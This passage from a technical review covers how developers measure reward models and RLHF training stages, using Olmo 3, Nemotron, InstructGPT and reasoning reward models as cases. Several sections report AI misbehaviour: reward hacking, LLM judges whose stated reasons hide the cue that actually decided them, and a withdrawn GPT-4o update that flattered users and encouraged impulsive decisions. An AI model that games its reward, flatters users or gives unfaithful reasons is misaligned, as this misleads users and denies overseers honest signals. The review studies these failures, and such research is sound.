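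Lai and colleagues don't report which behaviors the collapsed policy had learned, so this account of its collapse is a plausible guess. Simple padding is unlikely to be the cause, because any answer more than 40–60% longer than the reference answer automatically received −1.

### Training reward models on their reasons

Lai and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict and the other only if its reason also matched the reference. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the reasons during this training because Gemini would have cost too much. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The middle columns below are for HelpSteer3.

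| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

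Training on reasons raised the policy's average by 2.1 points with the smaller reward model and 2.3 with the larger one, compared with training on verdicts alone. The two smaller reward models give the cleaner comparison because they had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. The two larger ones differed by 3.9 points on RewardBench 2, so more accurate verdicts may explain part of the 2.3-point gain.

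Training improved the policy only in conversation. With the best reward model, its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from the starting policy's 26.5 to 60.2. Its scores on all five tests of maths, science, coding and exact instruction following fell slightly, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The reference reasons also gave the reward models information from Gemini, a much stronger model, that the verdict-only versions did not receive. Some of the benefit may come from learning which features of an answer Gemini identifies. Training a version on equally informative references unrelated to the verdict would help separate the two effects.

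### How well reasons predicted policy quality

Lai and colleagues calculated how well accuracy and fidelity score predicted the policies' averages. Their analysis covers seven reward models, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. Leaving out RRM-32B and recalculating the correlations from their published scores changes the picture considerably:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
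|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Fidelity score is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Even with all seven reward models, the 95% confidence intervals on HelpSteer3 overlap (−0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy, 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity).

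The accuracies on HelpSteer3 also span only 3.4 points, while the fidelity scores span 23, and a narrow range by itself lowers a correlation. With about 2,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could easily reorder several of the reward models. But the narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because accuracies on RewardBench 2 span 9.3 points and predicted policy quality no better.

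RRM-32B differs from the other six reward models in its origin as well as its reasons. According to *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), its developers started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The other six and the policy were all built from Qwen3 models. Malik and colleagues' PPO runs had gone badly when the reward model and the policy had different origins, so such a mismatch could have contributed to the collapse.

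The results for Qwen3-14B also weaken the case that poor reasons caused the collapse. Training it on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score by 4 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark, yet its policy did no worse, scoring 59.4 compared with 59.1 before.

### Whether a matching reason is a sound one

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and graded other models against them, so the measure may partly reward resemblance to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, at 1.6–5.6%. But GPT-5 with reasoning also did well, at 3.4–11.7%, so resemblance can't fully explain the low rates.

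The references are least trustworthy for PPE. Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer the voter preferred and asked it to explain why. Gemini's own judgments matched only 62.7% of the votes, so for over a third of the pairs it was probably explaining a choice it would not have made. The HelpSteer3 references are more trustworthy because they summarise reviews by several people.

People who checked 53 HelpSteer3 cases agreed closely with Gemini's grading (F1 score of 0.90). But like Gemini, they compared each reason with the Gemini-written reference, so their agreement doesn't show whether the references were right.

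Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using references at all, because a reason can be sound even if the reference omits it, or match the reference while relying on false claims. They instead check whether a reason's claims are true, cover the important differences and support the verdict. On two benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B reward model trained this way averaged 64.1, compared with 60.9 for one trained on verdicts from the same data. Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7, but it learned from different data.

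A more basic problem is that a written reason may not be what determined the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) falsely dated one answer in each pair to 1950 and the other to 2025. For creative writing, swapping the dates caused a 71-percentage-point change in how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text. The model never mentioned the dates in its written reasons.

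Those judges were asked for a verdict and then a reason, whereas a generative reward model writes its reasons first, which may give them more influence on the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that judges were much less sensitive to misleading labels when they had to record their evidence before scoring and could not revise it. Poor reasons could be a useful warning sign even when they don't determine the verdict, if the reward models that write them also tend to rely on poor cues.

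### Similar results from other groups

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split each human reviewer's explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate points, then measured what share of them a reward model found. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21%. Rewarding matching reasons as well as verdicts raised it to 37%. After verdict-only training, 62% of the reward model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

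They trained one policy with each kind of reward model and tested both on Arena-Hard v2:

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts | 62.0 | 19.1 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 69.1 | 21.2 |

The gain in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on hard prompts could be due to chance. The reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate, by 2.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning. Its more accurate verdicts may therefore have improved the policy as much as its better reasons.

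In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that verdict-only training made a reward model's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the model's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but its spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. (These rates are lower than Lai and colleagues' partly because the two studies used different references and graders.) Their method rewards a model for finding the differences that matter and cut spurious correctness to 4.6%. A Qwen2.5 policy trained with DPO on the resulting reward model's choices scored 56.4 on Arena-Hard. But a policy trained with Skywork's reward model, which gives a score without reasons, scored almost as high, at 55.1.

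In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, judges that wrote reasons usually trained worse policies than judges that didn't. The reasoning judges had learned from verdicts alone. A policy trained with one of them reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with the same judge before any verdict training had a rating of 542. Raychev and colleagues didn't grade the judges' reasons, so it isn't clear whether worse reasons were to blame.

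## How developers decide which stage to measure

Developers mostly use early measurements to discard bad options and find faults, then choose the final model by testing trained policies. Their published reports describe testing with benchmarks, human comparisons and informal hands-on use. Tests of a finished policy can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in offline and live tests, but withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

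### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI used agreement partly as a hiring test, favouring applicants who agreed with its researchers' rankings at least about 75% of the time. A second group of labellers, who weren't screened and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening therefore didn't make labellers more consistent with one another, though it may have improved their labels in other ways.

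OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. That instability would have carried over into policy training, because PPO's score-predicting model started as a copy of the reward model. The larger reward model would also have greatly increased the computing needed for policy training. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

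OpenAI also used the reward model to choose the fine-tuned models that it compared its policies with. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, but reward model scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes. OpenAI therefore trained for 16 passes and picked the version with the highest reward model score. This is a fairly safe way to use a reward model, because the scores are only used to choose among a few finished models, and none of them is trained to raise its score.

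OpenAI mainly measured success by how often labellers preferred a policy's answers to prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used for training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. However, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even labels that followed the training instructions perfectly would therefore have contained mistakes by the standard used in the evaluation.

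The human comparisons did not show that early policies had become worse at public benchmarks such as SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into PPO training reduced these declines but barely changed how often labellers preferred the policy.

### Trial runs and full runs in Olmo 3 and Nemotron

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe in unusual detail how they made these choices. To choose data for reinforcement learning, they trained an intermediate model on one dataset at a time and tracked its benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They tested changes to the algorithm on maths alone and occasionally ran the whole data mixture to check that it was stable. They developed the mixture on a 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one because they lacked the time and computing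 power to repeat the work.

One of the main Olmo 3 runs took about 1,000 seconds per step, so a 500-step trial run at that speed would take almost six days. Evaluation used another 10–20% of the computing budget while the team was developing the recipe.

Scores from a short run can also differ from those after longer training. The first release of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had trained for 750 steps. Continuing to 2,300 steps raised its score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 74.2 to 69.1.

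Rewards during training were a poor guide to which recipe was best. Policies trained on a single kind of task earned higher rewards on that task than policies trained on a mixture of tasks, but the mixture gave similar or better benchmark results. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the mixture reduced reward hacking.

One team replaced GPT-4o with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, to label preference pairs, and updated the set of models that wrote the answers. At first, the resulting policies were no better than those trained on an older dataset, and sometimes worse. The likely reason is that nearly all of the new answers were good, so the pairs contained little contrast. Measuring only the judge's accuracy could not have revealed this problem. The team got better results by adding answers from weaker models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

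To make the final choice, the team combined benchmark averages with "vibe tests", in which people read the model's answers to a set of questions. They ran reinforcement learning on two DPO-trained versions of their chat model, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score but better answers in the vibe test. They then compared the two resulting policies on average score, answer length and another vibe test. In one experiment, changing the maximum answer length hardly affected benchmark scores, but people who tried the models in an internal demo noticed undesirable behaviour.

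In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues chose their reward model mainly by its RewardBench score, despite weaknesses they had found in the benchmark. They then tested the policy after each training stage. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy on the reward model's scores raised its ArenaHard score by 20 points, to 90.1, but cut its IFEval score by 21 points, to 50.1. They think the reward model gave high scores to qualities that people like but that conflicted with exact instructions. The next stage rewarded instruction following directly, and the finished model scored 90.2 on IFEval.

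Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 models on all tasks at once, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on one domain after another. Without separate stages, a developer has to follow the scores over time, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) plots benchmark results throughout reinforcement learning. Nvidia also tracked the accuracy of its generative reward model on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test.

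Training on a mixture of datasets shows how much the whole mixture adds, but not which dataset was responsible. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) measures each dataset's effect by training a separate copy of the same starting model on each of five datasets. It uses the same tasks and settings to test the model before and after training, and gives a 95% interval for every gain. Training on the software engineering dataset raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding test, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

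### When rules or rubrics set the reward

Many developers now use software to check answers in maths, code and exact instruction following. For Olmo 3, one program compared maths answers with a reference, another ran tests on code, and a third checked constraints such as word limits. An ordinary language model scored chat answers from 0 to 1. This stage of training used no reward model trained on preference pairs, so its developers could not measure the usual ranking accuracy.

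Ettinger and colleagues checked the rewards in other ways. A model had written both the solution and the tests for many of the coding problems. They kept each of these problems only if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and they dropped any tests the solution failed. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they also sampled eight answers to each prompt and removed prompts that the starting policy solved more than 62.5% of the time, which is a rough check on reward variance.

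A rule can be perfectly accurate and still reward bad answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a badly written summary that earns full reward for staying under 300 words. In their early experiments, rewarding only rule-following lowered ArenaHard scores, so for one of their models they combined the rule with a reward model. Answers that broke the rule got 0, and the rest got between 1 and 2, depending on the reward model's score.

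For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly use rubrics, or written lists of criteria. A rubric for the bread question might require an answer to name yeast, mention carbon dioxide and explain what gluten does. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion separately. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, each score is 0, 0.5 or 1.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human labels.

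When a judge scores answers with a rubric, developers can check whether the criteria are right as well as whether the judge applies them accurately. *RubricBench* (2026) tests the criteria by comparing model-written rubrics with human standards. To improve how a judge applies the criteria, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score the same answers and uses the median score on each criterion as the reference.

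Neither check shows whether a rubric produces a better policy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests that directly by training policies with rubrics from different sources. Policies trained with rubrics from a rubric-writing model, itself trained with reinforcement learning, wrote better reports than those trained with general rubrics written by people or rubrics from GPT-5.

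A policy that judges its own answers is harder to monitor because its accuracy as a judge changes throughout training, and it may fail to detect the mistakes it tends to make in its answers. A developer can guard against this by having a separate judge grade some of the answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Closed laboratories publish much less about these decisions. An exception is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how a faulty update to ChatGPT passed the company's checks. OpenAI finished releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

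OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

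Before the release, the evidence was mostly positive:

- Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a live A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy.

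OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The live test was a weaker check than it seemed. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and OpenAI's A/B tests measure the same kind of ratings, along with users' choices between answers and how much they use the product. A policy trained to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers are no better. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

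OpenAI then changed its approval process. Problems with behaviour, such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- improve its offline and live tests

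The account gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how good the results looked or how much each change contributed.

### What each measurement costs and can miss

The table compares the main options. The times are rough and depend on the size of the model and the test.

| Measurement | Cost | Time | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labellers | A second label for each pair, often $1–10 | Days to weeks | Careless labellers, unclear instructions | Biases that labellers share |
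| Reward model accuracy | Scoring a few thousand answers | Minutes to hours | Reward models that have learned little or learned the wrong preference | Which of several good reward models suits the policy |
| Best-of-n | Many answers per prompt, but no training | Hours | Bad choices among the starting policy's answers | Errors on answers that appear only after training |
| Short trial run | Hundreds of training steps | Days | Unstable training, unhelpful data | Late gains and late reward hacking |
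| Full run with benchmarks | Up to hundreds of GPUs | Days to weeks | Lost skills, changes that work badly together | Behaviour that no benchmark covers |
| Human comparisons | Often $1–10 each | Days to weeks | Answers that people dislike | Convincing mistakes |
| Hands-on expert testing | Skilled staff time | Days | Unexpected changes in tone or behaviour | Rare problems |
| Live test | Exposing some users to possible harm | Days or longer | Problems in everyday use | Harm that users enjoy or that develops slowly |

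Small differences are expensive to detect at any stage. With 1,000 human comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. At the prices above, those comparisons would cost $1,000 to $10,000.

### When a cheap screen pays

Suppose a developer has ten candidate reward models and can afford to train only a few policies. A benchmark score has a correlation of $r$ with the quality of the policy that each reward model would produce. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal. A candidate with benchmark score $m$ then has an expected policy quality of $rm$. The highest of ten benchmark scores is 1.54 on average, so picking the top candidate gives an expected gain of

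$$1.54\,r$$

standard deviations over picking one at random. The gain is 0.92 at $r=0.6$ and 0.46 at $r=0.3$.

The developer could also shortlist the three candidates with the highest benchmark scores, train a policy with each and keep the best policy. The next table compares the options, assuming for now that the final test measures policy quality perfectly.

| Approach | Policies trained | Gain at $r=0.3$ | Gain at $r=0.6$ |
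|---|---|---|---|
| Train with the top candidate only | 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Train with three chosen at random | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Train with the top three | 3 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Train with all ten | 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

At $r=0.6$, the shortlist achieves 89% of the possible gain with 30% of the training runs. At $r=0.3$, it still achieves 74%, and even training with three random candidates is better than training with only the top-scoring one.

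A shortlist can also leave money for repeating runs, which matters when the final test is noisy. Suppose chance adds as much variance to a policy's measured score as true differences in quality do. Training once with each of the ten candidates then gives a gain of only 1.09. Training three times with each of the top three takes nine runs and gives about 1.25 at $r=0.6$ and 1.02 at $r=0.3$. In this example, the shortlist is better when $r$ is above roughly 0.4.

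The correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.61 for PPO in Wen and colleagues' simulation, but it was no higher than 0.12 on any public benchmark when Malik and colleagues tested nine matched reward models. At 0.12, the policy trained with the top-scoring of nine reward models is expected to be only 0.18 standard deviations better than average. When the correlation is this low, developers should use the benchmark to remove broken reward models and choose among the rest in some other way.

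How much the candidates differ also matters. The scores of the policies trained with those nine reward models had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so choosing the best of ten such candidates would gain only about 0.6 points over the average. By contrast, the best of the eight preference datasets listed for Tülu 2 produced a policy that scored about 3 points above the average for all eight. Developers may therefore gain more from training runs that compare datasets than from runs that compare good reward models.

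### Measuring only the final policy, or every stage

The argument for measuring only the final policy is that good results at each stage don't guarantee a good model. OpenAI's changes each looked beneficial alone but did harm together. A stage can also look worse than it is. DPO lowered the IFEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model from 77.9 to 75.9, so developers who allowed no drop in any score might have rejected DPO. But after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a policy first trained with DPO averaged 74.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for one trained without it. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, but the gap is large enough to suggest DPO was worthwhile.

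The argument for measuring individual stages is that a test of the final policy can show that something is wrong without showing where it began. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces such a fault in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on separate parts of the DPO data showed that pairs that simply preferred a larger model's answer to a smaller one's led to more sycophancy than pairs judged by a GPT model. As the paper's title indicates, the data were neutral, so reading the pairs might not have revealed the problem.

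Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can miss changes that happen during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for signs of power-seeking in Olmo 3, points out that a tendency could rise early in reinforcement learning and fall again later. Such a change matters if the developer may stop training early or reuse an intermediate version.

A developer can get most of this benefit without running every test at every stage. Saving a version of the model after each stage takes few resources compared with training it. When a fault turns up in the final policy, the developer can write a test for it and run it on the saved versions. Outside researchers could do this for Olmo 3 because its developers had published the intermediate versions along with the final one.
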